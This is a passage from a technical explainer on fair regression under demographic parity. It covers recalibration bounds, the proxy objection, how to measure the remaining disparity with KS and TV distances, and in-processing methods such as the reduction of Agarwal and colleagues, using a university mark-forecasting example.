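where ŵ holds the multipliers that the search returns, and ‖ŵ‖ stands for their root mean square size. The benchmark is the best deterministic predictor for which each group's cumulative distribution function stays within ε_s/2 of the population's. The factor of one half is there because a gap in one band can be twice as large as the gap between the cumulative functions.

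Small groups enter through σ. Two equal groups give σ² = 2, and a 10 per cent minority gives 9.1, so the same bound then takes 4.6 times as many students. (The conference slides of Chzhen and colleagues double σ² to allow for the two multipliers per constraint, which changes only the constant.)

Chzhen and colleagues note that ‖w*‖ is at most of order 1/ε and conclude that the slack ε can be as small as 1/√T without harming the rate. This is right for fairness, but the risk bound also contains ‖ŵ‖. If the fitted multipliers were of order 1/ε, an ε of 1/√T would leave an error that doesn't shrink as T grows, so the 1/√T rate for accuracy is guaranteed only when ε is fixed.

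The constants are very large. One version of the proof multiplies σ²/T by 3⁴ · 2¹¹ = 165,888 and by the cube of a logarithm. For two equal groups and T = 5,000, the bound on the total violation is about 310, although the violation can't exceed 1.

These bounds assume that η and τ are known. Replacing them with estimates adds a term to each. The fairness bound grows by

√( E Σ_s (τ̂_s(X) − τ_s(X))² / p_s² ),

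which more unlabelled data can't reduce. If τ̂ is typically off by 0.05, this is 0.14 for two equal groups and 0.50 when one group has a 10 per cent share. The quality of η̂ still doesn't affect fairness, but the group-blind version needs a good model of who belongs to which group.

The bound is pessimistic because errors in τ̂ create disparity only if they fail to cancel among students who receive the same forecast. A noisy classifier can therefore keep disparity low if it is right on average at each forecast value.

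A classifier can also fail without warning. If τ̂ returned p_1 for every student, the factors 1 − τ̂_s(x)/p_s would all be zero, the multipliers would stay at zero, and the predictions would keep nearly all of their original disparity. The algorithm's measure of violation would still be zero because it relies on τ̂, so detecting the problem requires data with recorded gender.

The risk bound has two additional terms. The first is at most 8M · E|η̂ − η|, as in the 2020 bound. The second is √2 · ‖ŵ‖ times the error term for τ̂ above, so a bad classifier increases the bound more when the correction is strong.

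### Experiments

Chzhen and colleagues tested the algorithm by predicting crime rates in 1,984 US communities, the grades of 2,000 law students and the ages of 2,000 adults from census data. The groups were white and non-white for the first two datasets, and men and women for the third. They used 40 per cent of each dataset to fit a linear regression for η and a logistic regression for τ, another 40 per cent as unlabelled data and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times.

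They compared the results with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which trains under the constraint, and gave that method either the labelled part alone or both parts. They judged their algorithm to be competitive or better in both cases, based on plots of error against KS distance. The difference in computing time was much clearer. The table gives the average training time in seconds for one level of slack, on a laptop.

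| Dataset | 2024 algorithm | Agarwal and colleagues, both parts | Agarwal and colleagues, labelled part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 5.9 | 378 | 199 |
| Law school | 0.8 | 241 | 136 |
| Census | 3.7 | 175 | 97 |

The experiments depart from the theory, whose bounds require a fresh example for each step of the search. The crime data leave about 800 unlabelled communities, but the search ran for 15,000 steps, so it went through the same records about 19 times. The law school search ran for 5,000 steps and the census search for 10,000.

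The authors also tested whether controlling the gradient matters in practice by running five search methods, including plain stochastic gradient descent, on the crime and law school data. All five performed similarly at moderate and high disparity. At low disparity, where the theory predicts a benefit from controlling the gradient, the methods built on Allen-Zhu's work were more stable.

### The objection that parity works through proxies

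A group-blind predictor satisfies parity by adjusting each person's prediction according to how much their features resemble those of a group. Ana's prediction falls from 24 to 22.4 because her features are typical of women. Another woman with η = 23 and τ = 0.5 keeps her 23 and overtakes Ana. A man with Ana's features would also lose 1.6 marks, although men as a group gain from the correction.

Lipton and colleagues made this objection to classifiers that use the group in training but not in prediction. They simulated a firm that had hired on work experience alone, where men averaged 11 years and women 5. A classifier trained for parity without access to gender came close to equal hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men. They also proved that, for given acceptance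 rates in the two groups, a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as any group-blind rule. Separate thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, and a firm can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group is rejected as a result.

Divol and Gaucher's theorem shows that the most accurate fair group-blind predictor itself depends on Δ(x), which amounts to an estimate of the missing attribute. The problem is therefore not specific to one training method or to a badly chosen model.

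The objection also concerns incentives, since a feature that predicts gender and nothing else can improve a group-blind model. Suppose the university has only an entrance-test score, and marks depend on gender only through that score. Half of the students are women, τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η = 20 + 8τ. The average η is 25.3 for women and 22.7 for men. Parity requires τ to average one half among students who receive the same forecast, so fair forecasts are uncorrelated with τ and, because η is linear in τ, with η. The best fair forecast is therefore 24 for everyone, which adds 5.33 squared marks to the mean squared error.

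If the features also include first names, and these reveal gender, the best group-blind predictor becomes rank matching and the added error falls to 1.90. But two students whose scores both give η = 24 now get different predictions, 22.5 for the one with a woman's name and 25.5 for the one with a man's name. The model is formally blind to gender, yet it treats them exactly as a group-aware model would. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less suspect under disparate treatment law than one that uses the attribute openly.

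*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds the longer-term concern that, if a forecast gives higher scores for features common in a group, it can push members of that group towards fields where they are already well represented and reinforce stereotypes.

Divol and Gaucher accept the criticism, but their main reply is that the attribute may be unavailable or legally off limits, which leaves only a weaker correction or none. The university can also limit the harm by choosing the features. The formula works for any set of them, so the university can leave names and hair length out of both η̂ and τ̂ and still have exact parity in principle. This reduces accuracy, in the example by the difference between 5.33 and 1.90.

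If some students state their gender, the university can use it in their forecasts. Generali Lince and colleagues show that a recorded or noisy version of the attribute can be added to the features. For a student who has stated her gender, τ is then 0 or 1, and her correction no longer depends on how typical her other features are. Students who decline still get a forecast based on resemblance. The university can't do this if the law forbids using gender, and if it is free to use gender, it has little reason to choose the group-blind method.

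## Measuring the disparity that remains

The university can check any of these corrected models in the same way. It sets aside a test sample of students who played no part in fitting the model, choosing its settings or computing the correction, and runs the finished predictor on them. It then measures the KS distance between the women's forecasts and the men's. Computing this distance requires sorting the forecasts once but doesn't require the students' marks, so the test students can come from this year's intake.

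### A confidence band for one group and for two

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, used earlier for the unlabelled sample, bounds the error in estimating the share of a group with forecasts at or below a cut-off. With n test students from the group, the error is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) at every cut-off at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 500 women and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.061. If 40 per cent of them have a forecast of 24 or less, the share among all women is between 34 and 46 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The usual margin for a single cut-off fixed in advance is smaller, about 0.044.

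Sampling error in both groups affects the measured KS distance. Giving each group half of the 5 per cent failure probability and adding the margins gives ±0.132 for two groups of 500. This margin is wider than necessary, because two independent samples rarely both have large errors. Underwood and Paillusson (2024), in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*, use the joint probability of the two errors. Their inequality gives ±0.102, and they suspect that a tighter one exists. With this margin, a measured KS distance of 0.07 is compatible with any true value from 0 to 0.17.

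If only one scholarship line matters, the university can compare the groups there and nowhere else. The margin for that difference is about 0.062.

### The noise floor

Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the measured KS is positive even under perfect parity. For continuous outputs, its average is about

0.87 · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The constant is √(π/2) · ln 2, which Yamaguchi and Saito (2021) use in *Second-level randomness test based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* to check random number generators. The documentation of Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, also gives the variance of the limiting distribution, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

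Wei and Dudley (2011) give the matching test in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*. If both groups share one continuous distribution, the measured KS exceeds 1.36 · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) in at most 5 per cent of tests. They prove this for groups of equal size with at least 108 members each. For equal groups of 4 to 107, the probability is at most 5.4 per cent. For unequal groups, they checked sizes up to 200 by computer and conjecture the result for larger sizes.

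| Test group sizes | Average KS under exact parity | Value that 5% of tests exceed under exact parity | 95% margin around a measured KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 115 | 0.126 | 0.198 | ±0.234 |
| 100 and 900 | 0.092 | 0.143 | ±0.162 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.055 | 0.086 | ±0.102 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.027 | ±0.032 |

The third column helps to decide whether there is a disparity, and the fourth whether it is small. With 500 students per group, a measured value of 0.07 is not evidence of disparity, because it is below 0.086, but it doesn't show parity either, because the true value could be 0.17. The measured value plus the margin must be below 0.1 to show that the true KS is at most 0.1. Even a perfectly fair model needs about 1,200 test students per group to pass that test on average, and about 4,900 for a limit of 0.05.

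On average, the measured KS is at least the true distance and at most roughly the true distance plus the floor, so subtracting the floor can underestimate the true distance. When the disparity is large, the average is close to the true distance, because the largest gap stays near one cut-off, where the sampling errors average out to zero. Averaging over 30 splits into training and test data doesn't remove the floor, since every split has it.

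Chzhen and colleagues tested on 30 per cent of each dataset. On the US crime data this leaves about 291 and 307 communities in the two groups, which gives a floor of 0.07. The corrected random forests had a KS of 0.09 with the grid method and 0.08 with rank matching, close to what exact parity would give.

The results for 649 Portuguese school students are harder to understand. A test set of 195, with about 115 girls and 80 boys, has a floor of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The reported values are 0.05 for the grid method and 0.02 for rank matching, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. A coarse grid lowers the floor because the samples can differ at fewer cut-offs, but the floor would still be 0.06 with only two equally common output values, and rank matching doesn't round at all. On the Genoa data, 1,500 test students give a floor of at least 0.045 however they divide by gender,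 and the reported values are 0.02 and 0.01. The experiment descriptions don't explain why the values are so low. These values can't be taken as estimates of the true disparity, or compared with KS values computed on independent test samples.

The university can find the floor for its own outputs, including the effect of ties, by shuffling the gender labels of the test students a thousand times and recomputing the KS distance each time. The average of these distances is the floor, and the value that 5 per cent of them exceed replaces the value in the third column of the table.

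### Why total variation needs binning

No such margin exists for the TV distance between continuous outputs. Two samples from continuous distributions share no values, so the set of forecasts given to women contains all of the women's forecasts and none of the men's. The TV distance between the samples is therefore 1, whether the population distributions are identical or completely separate. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) notes that no estimator of TV is consistent for all distributions, whereas the KS distance between samples always converges to the KS distance between the populations.

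Hore and Barber (2026) prove a stronger result in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. If a method gives a valid 95 per cent upper limit on TV for any pair of distributions, then for continuous distributions it must return the useless limit of 1 in at least 95 per cent of samples. This holds even if the two distributions are the same, and however large the samples are.

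The grid method avoids the problem because its outputs take finitely many values. With K values, consistent estimation requires samples much larger than K/log K, which is easy to satisfy for 61 grid values. TV still has a higher noise floor than KS. If all K values are equally common, the estimated TV distance under exact parity averages about 0.4 · √(K − 1) · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For two groups of 500, this is 0.10 with 17 values and 0.20 with 61, compared with 0.055 for KS.

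Continuous forecasts have to be binned before the TV distance is computed, and the result depends on the bins. In the earlier example, where the women's forecasts are 0.05 marks higher than the men's, the TV distance is 0 with half-mark bins and 1 with bins 0.05 marks wide. Binning can lower the distance but never raise it, so a small binned distance doesn't rule out a large one at a finer scale.

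Hore and Barber propose a "blurred" TV distance instead. They add random noise from the same distribution to both groups' values before comparing them, and the resulting distance has upper and lower confidence limits that hold for any distributions and sample sizes. With normal noise of half a mark, the blurred distance is about 0.005 for the 0.05-mark shift and stays at 0.2 for the two-mark shift. The amount of noise is still a choice, and it should match the smallest difference in forecasts that anyone will act on.

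### Locating a fault

A high KS distance on the test sample shows that there is a problem but does not identify the cause. To find it, it helps to compute the distance on the recalibration sample, the test sample and the first intake that receives forecasts. On the recalibration sample, the grid method should bring the distance close to zero, well below the usual floor, because it chose the multipliers to match those same students.

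| Fault | Recalibration sample | Test sample | Students in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties in the base model, or a search that stopped early | High | High | High |
| Recalibration on the training sample | Near zero | High | High |
| Too few people in one group | Near zero | High, and unstable between samples | High |
| Population has changed | Near zero | Near the floor | High |
| Errors in the recorded group | Near zero | Near the floor | Near the floor |
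| Disparity between combinations of attributes | Near zero for each attribute | Near the floor for each attribute | Near the floor for each attribute |

Ties are also visible in the base model, where many people share the same value of η̂. The remedies are the tie-breaking noise and longer search described earlier.

A small group causes real disparity as well as noisy measurement. If the university has only 100 unlabelled students in one group and very many in the other, rank matching leaves a true KS distance of about 0.12 on average, even when it works exactly as designed. With 1,000 students in the small group, the distance falls to 0.04. When the total sample size is limited, sampling equal numbers from each group is better for both rank matching and testing. The table of floors gives 0.055 for two groups of 500, compared with 0.092 for groups of 100 and 900. The group shares p_s must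 still come from a random sample of the whole population.

### Reusing the training sample, and the law-school experiment

Recalibrating on the training students is harmful when the model overfits. The university can detect overfitting before any correction by comparing the spread of η̂ in each group between training students and new students.

In their law school experiment, Chzhen and colleagues tested how extra unlabelled data affects a forest trained on a tenth of the dataset, about 2,065 students. The table gives the full results as averages and standard deviations over the 30 runs. The first row is for recalibration on the training students alone.

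| Extra unlabelled data | Students added | Mean squared error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.096 ± 0.012 | 0.046 ± 0.005 |
| One tenth | 2,065 | 0.093 ± 0.011 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
| Two tenths | 4,130 | 0.092 ± 0.010 | 0.041 ± 0.005 |
| Four tenths | 8,260 | 0.090 ± 0.010 | 0.039 ± 0.005 |
| Eight tenths | 16,519 | 0.089 ± 0.010 | 0.038 ± 0.004 |

Every step is smaller than one standard deviation, but the averages are more precise than single runs. With 30 independent runs, the standard error of an average disparity would be about 0.001, so the fall from 0.046 to 0.038 is probably real. The fall of 0.007 in squared error is less certain.

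The true disparity in the last row could be close to zero, because the reported figure may be as low as a test set of this size allows. Fitting uses a tenth of the data and recalibration uses eight tenths, which leaves at most a tenth, or 2,065 students, for testing. Even if those students divided equally between white and non-white, the noise floor for KS would be 0.038. This comparison holds only if the paper's measure, which it labels "DDP" without defining, is the KS distance.

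Labelled data made more difference to accuracy. In the paper's main experiment, the same method trained on seven tenths of the law school data had a lower mean squared error (0.061, compared with 0.089 here), as expected from the accuracy bound.

### When the population changes

A test sample from the same year as the recalibration sample can't reveal a change in the next intake. The university should therefore recompute the KS distance on each new intake as soon as it has the school records, without waiting for marks.

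As with the TV distance, the triangle inequality implies that the disparity can rise by at most the KS distance between the women's old and new forecasts plus the corresponding distance for the men. In the earlier model, η̂ is spread evenly from 20 to 30 for women and from 18 to 28 for men, and the correction uses rank matching. If the women's forecasts are a mark higher the next year and the men's are unchanged, the disparity rises from 0 to 0.1, which equals the limit. If both groups' forecasts are a mark higher, the limit is 0.2 but the disparity stays at zero, because both groups move by the same number of ranks.

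A change in the group shares alone doesn't affect parity, though the old weights no longer give the most accurate fair predictor. A change in how marks depend on the features doesn't affect parity either, but it makes the forecasts worse, and detecting this requires new marks.

### Errors in the recorded group

Wrong records are the hardest fault to see, because the correction equalises the recorded groups and the test compares the same recorded groups. Suppose the groups are equally large, a share e of each is recorded as the other, and the forecasts have the same distribution in both recorded groups. At any cut-off, the true gap between women and men is then

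2e × (the gap between women recorded as men and men recorded as women).

The correctly recorded students don't appear in the formula because parity between the recorded groups cancels their contribution. The true KS distance can't exceed 2e, even if the errors are concentrated in one part of the population, such as weak students.

With the same two-mark difference and 5 per cent of each group misrecorded, rank matching lowers the forecasts of recorded women by about 0.9 marks and raises those of recorded men by the same amount. Women recorded as men end up about 3.8 marks above men recorded as women, a gap of 0.38 on a ten-mark range. The true KS distance is therefore about 0.04, while the measured distance stays at the floor.

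If the forecasts don't depend on the recorded group and errors in the records are unrelated to the forecasts, the measured distance is (1 − 2e) times the true one, apart from sampling noise. At an error rate of 5 per cent, that is 90 per cent of the true distance. In both cases the university needs an outside estimate of e, for example from asking a random sample of students to confirm their records.

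### Several attributes at once

Parity for each attribute separately doesn't guarantee parity for their combinations. Suppose the university has equal numbers of state-school women, private-school women, state-school men and private-school men. It gives scholarships to 60 per cent of state-school women and 60 per cent of private-school men, but to 40 per cent of each of the other two groups. Half of each gender and half of each school type receive one, so there is parity for both attributes, but the rates for the combinations differ by 20 points.

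The remedy is to treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, since rank matching handles any number of groups. Parity between all the combinations also implies parity for each attribute. But the groups quickly become small. Two genders and five regions make ten groups, so 5,000 unlabelled students leave 500 in each. Rank matching leaves an average KS distance of about 0.08 between two groups of that size, compared with 0.035 between two groups of 2,500.

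Testing also becomes harder, because ten groups form 45 pairs and the largest of 45 noisy distances is higher than a typical one. With 100 test students per group, a single pair would need a measured KS above 0.19 to show disparity at the 5 per cent level. Allowing for all 45 pairs raises this threshold to about 0.27. Merging the smallest combinations lowers both thresholds but can hide disparity between the groups that were merged.

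## Training with the fairness constraint built in

Recalibration starts from a finished model. In-processing methods change the training instead, and the most general one for regression is the 2019 reduction by Agarwal and colleagues. In their 2024 paper, Chzhen and colleagues call it the apparent "gold standard" among generic in-processing methods. The university chooses a family of models, such as linear models or boosted trees, and a slack ε_s for each group. The method looks for the most accurate predictor from that family such that

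|P(f(X) ≥ z | S = s) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ ε_s for every group s and every cut-off z.

It uses students' gender during training, but not at prediction time unless gender is one of the features.

The slack limits each group's distance from the whole population, not the KS distance between the groups. With equal numbers of women and men, a slack of 0.05 for both allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between them. If women are 10 per cent of the students, the same slack allows only 5.6 points, because the population is then mostly men and the women's constraint is the tighter of the two.

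### Turning regression into yes/no questions

A forecast on a half-mark grid amounts to 60 yes/no answers about whether it is at least 0.5, at least 1, and so on up to 30. The method rounds each forecast down to the grid and measures its error at the middle of the grid step. Moving a forecast past the cut-off z changes the student's squared error by z − Y. For a student who scored 24, passing the cut-off at 20 lowers the squared error by 4, and passing the one at 26 raises it by 2. A forecast's squared error is that of the lowest possible forecast plus the changes at all the cut-offs it passes.

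Regression is now cost-sensitive classification, in which each wrong answer has its own penalty. Every classifier has the form "f(x) is at least z", so the 60 answers for a student can't contradict each other. Parity also reduces to 60 conditions per group, because a rounded forecast reaches a cut-off between two grid values exactly when it reaches the higher of the two.

The grid restricts the outputs, as it does in the plug-in method, and *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* calls this restriction a key limitation of the reduction.

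### The game between the models and the multipliers

Each parity condition has a multiplier, which acts as a toll on passing a cut-off. With λ_{s,z} as the net multiplier for group s at cut-off z, passing z costs a student in group s

z − Y + λ_{s,z}/p_s − Σ_{s'} λ_{s',z}.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and too many women pass the cut-off at 24. Setting the women's multiplier there to 0.5 and the men's to 0 gives a penalty of 0.5 when a woman passes and a penalty of −0.5 when a man does. For a woman with a recorded mark of 24.25, passing lowers the error by 0.25 but raises the sum of error and penalty by 0.25. For a man with a mark of 23.75, passing raises the error by 0.25 but lowers the sum by 0.25. The reduction builds these penalties into the training data, whereas the plug-in method applies similar ones to the outputs of a fitted model.

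To find the tolls, the method sets up a game that Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) had used for yes/no decisions in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. One player chooses models to minimise the error plus the tolls. The other sets the multipliers, whose total can't exceed a budget B, to maximise the same quantity. Each round has five steps:

1. Give every constraint a share of the budget that grows exponentially with its running score. All scores start at zero.
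2. Train the model with the lowest error plus tolls.
3. Form an equal mixture of all the models trained so far, and average the multipliers used so far.
4. Train one more model against the average multipliers, to find how much either player could still gain by switching. Stop if the gain is at most a chosen tolerance ν.
5. Otherwise, add to each constraint's score a small multiple of the amount by which the newest model exceeds the slack. This amount is negative if the model is within the slack. Then start the next round.

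The result is the mixture, which forecasts a student's mark by drawing one of its models at random. Mixing allows intermediate compromises between error and parity, because the mixture's error and its gap at each cut-off are averages over the models. For example, replacing a model with a constant forecast half of the time halves the model's gap at every cut-off. But the random draw also adds error. If two equally likely models differ by 2 marks for a student, drawing one of them adds 1 squared mark to the expected squared error compared with forecasting the midpoint. Always forecasting the midpoint would avoid this, but it can break parity.

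Step 2 is awkward in practice because 5,000 students and 60 cut-offs give a classification problem with 300,000 rows, and standard software may not fit classifiers of this form. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a shortcut. They replace each student's recorded mark with the forecast that has the lowest total cost for that student, then run an ordinary least-squares regression. In the example, the woman's 24.25 becomes 23.5 and the man's 23.75 becomes 24.

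On data from 1,000 law students, one training call for a linear model took 3.5 seconds with the shortcut and 18.9 seconds without it, and the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were mostly as good. But the shortcut only approximates the best model, while the guarantee assumes the exact one. On census income data, training with the shortcut did slightly worse than the 2018 method, which enforces parity at only one threshold. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to their shortcuts.

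### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on how flexible the models are. Agarwal and colleagues measure this by the Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the classifiers "f(x) is at least z" can match random plus and minus signs on n examples. They assume it shrinks like n^(−β), where β is at most 1/2. (This β is unrelated to the smoothing parameter in recalibration.) Linear models with a fixed number of features reach β = 1/2, and more flexible families have a smaller β.

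With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the mixture's loss is then within order n^(−β) of the loss of the best mixture from the same family that meets the slack. Each group's deviation from the population is at most ε_s plus a term of order n_s^(−β), where n_s is the number of labelled students in the group. The result covers any bounded loss that doesn't change too abruptly, including absolute and quantile losses.

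Part of the deviation is deliberate, because the algorithm has to allow more slack on the training data than the university wants in the population. Otherwise, sampling error could rule out the best fair mixture. For 2,500 women, 60 cut-offs and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's formula adds at least 0.126 to the women's slack. If the groups are the same size, that allows a gap of 25 points on the training data even when the target is zero. Agarwal and colleagues instead tried a range of slacks in their experiments and kept the models with the best trade-offs on the training data, which is the sensible way to use the method.

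The number of rounds is at most

16B² ln(4GL + 1)/ν²,

where G is the number of groups. A large budget B is necessary for small violations and a small ν for low error. The theorem takes B proportional to n^β and ν to n^(−β), so the bound grows like n^(4β), up to a logarithm. For β = 1/2 and 5,000 students that is 25 million rounds, before constants, with two trainings in each.

With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the constants raise the limit to almost nine billion rounds. The remaining violation then exceeds the training slack by at most 0.02, but the extra loss could still be as much as 36 squared marks. Real runs stop far earlier because step 4 checks the actual progress. Chzhen and colleagues timed runs that took minutes for each level of slack. They also point out that the method's theory doesn't show that it is computationally efficient.

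### Limiting each group's error instead

Agarwal and colleagues also study a second notion of fairness, bounded group loss, which requires the average loss in each group to stay below a limit ζ_s. It guards against large errors in a small group, which parity checks miss. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, and it doesn't require making predictions worse for one group to match another.

This constraint needs no grid, because it uses the same loss as the objective. Each round is a weighted regression in which students in group s have weight 1 + λ_s/p_s. If women are 20 per cent of the students and their multiplier is 0.3, each woman has weight 2.5 instead of 1. The limit may be impossible to meet, whereas a constant forecast always satisfies parity. If the limit can't be met, the algorithm can report failure, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a sign that the group needs more data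 or more informative features.

### Penalties and constraints for particular models

Other in-processing methods work with only one type of model and usually replace parity with a condition that is easier to optimise. In 2017, Richard Berk and colleagues proposed convex penalties for linear models. The penalties grow with the differences between predictions for people in different groups, and they give more weight to pairs whose recorded outcomes are similar. Convexity makes the training problem easy to solve, but the penalties don't target demographic parity, because they only lightly penalise a gap in predictions that matches a gap in recorded outcomes.

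Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, also compare people with similar outcomes. They divide the marks into bands and ask that women and men whose marks fall in the same band be equally likely to receive a forecast in that band. They justify the bands by arguing that a difference in average grades of less than 5 per cent of the scale, or 1.5 marks out of 30, shouldn't count as mistreatment. They also divide continuous sensitive attributes, such as age, into bands.

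The exact condition is hard to optimise, so they relax it to equal average predictions within each band. For a linear or kernel model, this is a linear constraint on the weights. In the strictest version, the weight vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the groups' average feature vectors. With a single band covering all marks, the relaxed constraint only requires women and men to have the same average forecast. For kernel models, their theorem bounds the excess loss and the unfairness at a rate of about 1/√n, but only for training under the original constraint. The relaxed version comes close only if the two measures of unfairness nearly agree, which a user can check on the data. The fairness error also depends on the number of students in each combination of band and group, which can be small.

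Adrián Pérez-Suay and colleagues (2017) add a penalty to kernel ridge regression for dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. The penalty measures correlation between flexible transformations of the two, so it can detect differences in the spread or shape of the predictions as well as in their average. The solution has a closed form, but the method works only for squared error and kernel predictors.

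Edward Raff and colleagues (2018) change how decision trees choose splits. A standard tree chooses the split that most improves the prediction of the outcome. Their fair forests also penalize splits that separate the groups, so a split on school type scores lower if women and men attend different types of school. This method targets average predictions rather than the whole distribution of predictions.

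### Neural networks

Recent work on neural networks divides over the same choice between averages and distributions. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that full parity may cost accuracy for nothing if the concern is a gap in average predictions. They add to the squared error a multiple of

Var( E[f(X) | S] ),

the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. For two groups this is p_1 p_−1 times the squared difference of the group means. It never exceeds U, the disparity measure based on gaps at each rank, and equals it when the gap is the same at every rank. In the earlier example where women's predictions are ten marks higher at a tenth of the ranks, this variance is 0.25 and U is 2.5.

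With two groups, the average prediction for each is easy to compute. The method is meant for continuous sensitive attributes, where few people share the same value, so it estimates the averages with a second network, which learns to predict the predictor's output from the sensitive attribute alone. The penalty pushes down the predictions of people for whom this average is above the overall mean and pushes up those of the others. The second network has to be refitted as the predictor changes, so the two train in alternation.

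Petrulionyte and colleagues tested this on 21 regression datasets with partly synthetic attributes, and on the US crime data with ten continuous demographic attributes. One existing method smooths over a grid of attribute values and would have needed 3.6 trillion grid points for ten attributes, so they first compressed the ten into two for that method. Their approach matched or beat the alternatives in the trade-off between error and variance of the average prediction. The comparison favours their approach somewhat, since two of the rivals aim at full independence, which the score doesn't measure. But their approach also uses part of the data to fit the second network, so its predictor learns from fewer labels than its rivals.

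*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) instead penalises any dependence between forecasts and protected attributes, because groups in a regression problem can have the same average forecast but very different distributions. Suppose forecasts are normally distributed with a mean of 24 for both women and men, and a standard deviation of 1 mark for women and 3 for men. The variance penalty is zero, yet 16 per cent of the men and 0.1 per cent of the women have a forecast above 27. Mean parity would therefore be a poor substitute for full independence at a university that awards scholarships by cut-off.

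### How the guarantees compare

The reduction is the natural method to compare with plug-in recalibration because it is one of the few of these methods with guarantees for parity of the whole distribution.

| | Reduction | Plug-in recalibration (group-aware) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with | Best mixture in the chosen family that meets the slack | Best fair predictor of any form |
| Fairness error depends on | Flexibility of the family, labelled students per group | Grid size, unlabelled students per group |
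| Distance | KS, from each group to the population | TV, between the groups |
| Data | Labelled only | Labelled and unlabelled |
| Trainings | Two per round, for each level of slack | One |

Each accuracy guarantee covers a case that the other doesn't. If the university must use a linear model and marks aren't linear in the features, the reduction still approaches the best fair mixture of linear models, while the plug-in bound keeps a term for the base model's error that doesn't vanish. If the university can use any model, the best fair predictor overall is the more demanding benchmark. A rich enough family of models can come close to it, but then β falls and the reduction's guarantee weakens. Fukuchi's optimality result also applies here, because it compares recalibration with every consistently fair method, including those that build the constraint into training.

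The difference on fairness matters more for flexible models. The reduction chooses its models and checks their parity on the same students, so its bound has to cover every model in the family. A family of deep trees that can fit any pattern of signs has a Rademacher complexity that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee. In practice, Agarwal and colleagues found that boosted trees heavily overfitted their samples of 2,000 records, and they reported trees only for the larger datasets. Recalibration avoids the problem by using fresh students, but as Chzhen and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, it needs the extra assumption that predictions have no ties.

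The reduction as published can't use unlabelled students. The parity constraint doesn't depend on marks, so one could in principle add this year's intake as rows with a fairness penalty but no error term, though the theorem doesn't cover that version. The university must also repeat the whole training procedure for each level of slack it wants to consider, whereas mixing the base model with its rank-matched version gives every level from one training run.

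### When correcting afterwards loses accuracy

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues objected in 2018 that post-processing isn't guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues had given an example where it doesn't, for equalised odds and a yes/no outcome, in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017).

Suppose half of all borrowers repay. The sensitive attribute matches the outcome for 95 per cent of them, another feature X matches it for 90 per cent, and the errors of the two are unrelated. The model may use only one feature, so ordinary training picks the sensitive attribute. A correction after training can then use only that attribute, and to satisfy equalised odds it must give everyone the same prediction, with a squared error of 0.25. Training under the constraint would pick X, which satisfies equalised odds with a squared error of 0.09.

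This example doesn't carry over to demographic parity as it stands. X equals 1 for 86 per cent of one group and 14 per cent of the other, so a model based on X is far from parity. The only single one-feature model that satisfies parity is a constant, and building the constraint into training brings almost no improvement.

The same mechanism does work under parity if the neglected feature is unrelated to the group. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the average mark is 25.2 for women and 22.8 for men. A test score contributes a further T marks, where T has mean 0, standard deviation about 1 and the same distribution in both groups. A one-feature model trained without the constraint uses gender, which explains 1.44 squared marks of variation, while T explains only 1. Recalibration then gives everyone a forecast of 24, at an average squared distance of 2.44 from η. Training under parity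 uses T instead and forecasts 24 + T, at a distance of 1.44.

The loss comes from the restriction to one feature. A base model that used both features would, after rank matching, also forecast 24 + T, which is the best fair predictor of any form. Group-aware recalibration removes the differences between groups, so a base model with limited capacity wastes it by learning them. The correction needs only an accurate ordering within each group. The university can get this even from one-feature models by fitting one for women and one for men, since gender has no predictive value within either group and both models would pick T. This remedy isn't available in group-blind prediction, so the restricted-class argument is stronger there.

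Woodworth and colleagues' other example uses an unrestricted family, but with a loss such as the yes/no error rate, for which the best classifier outputs a decision and discards the underlying score. A model fitted under squared error keeps the score, so the problem disappears with a rich family. Evidence from classification fits this. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) covers more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks, and in its experiments, correcting the most accurate model could reach every optimal trade-off between accuracy and parity of error rates. Those results don't concern regression or demographic parity, but they suggest that the restricted-class problem is rare when people can choose a strong model.

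Woodworth and colleagues train a model under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then correct it on the other half. They prove this procedure nearly optimal for yes/no predictions under equalised odds. A university that has to use a simple model could do the same to predict marks. The fairness bound for group-aware recalibration holds for any base model without ties, including one trained under a constraint. A mild constraint in training would steer the simple model towards features like T.

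## How the approaches compare in experiments, and how to choose

For regression under demographic parity, most of the evidence on whether to correct a model or train it under the constraint comes from one benchmark. Chzhen and colleagues ran it in 2020 and used it in both of their papers that year, once for the grid method and once for rank matching. It has five datasets:

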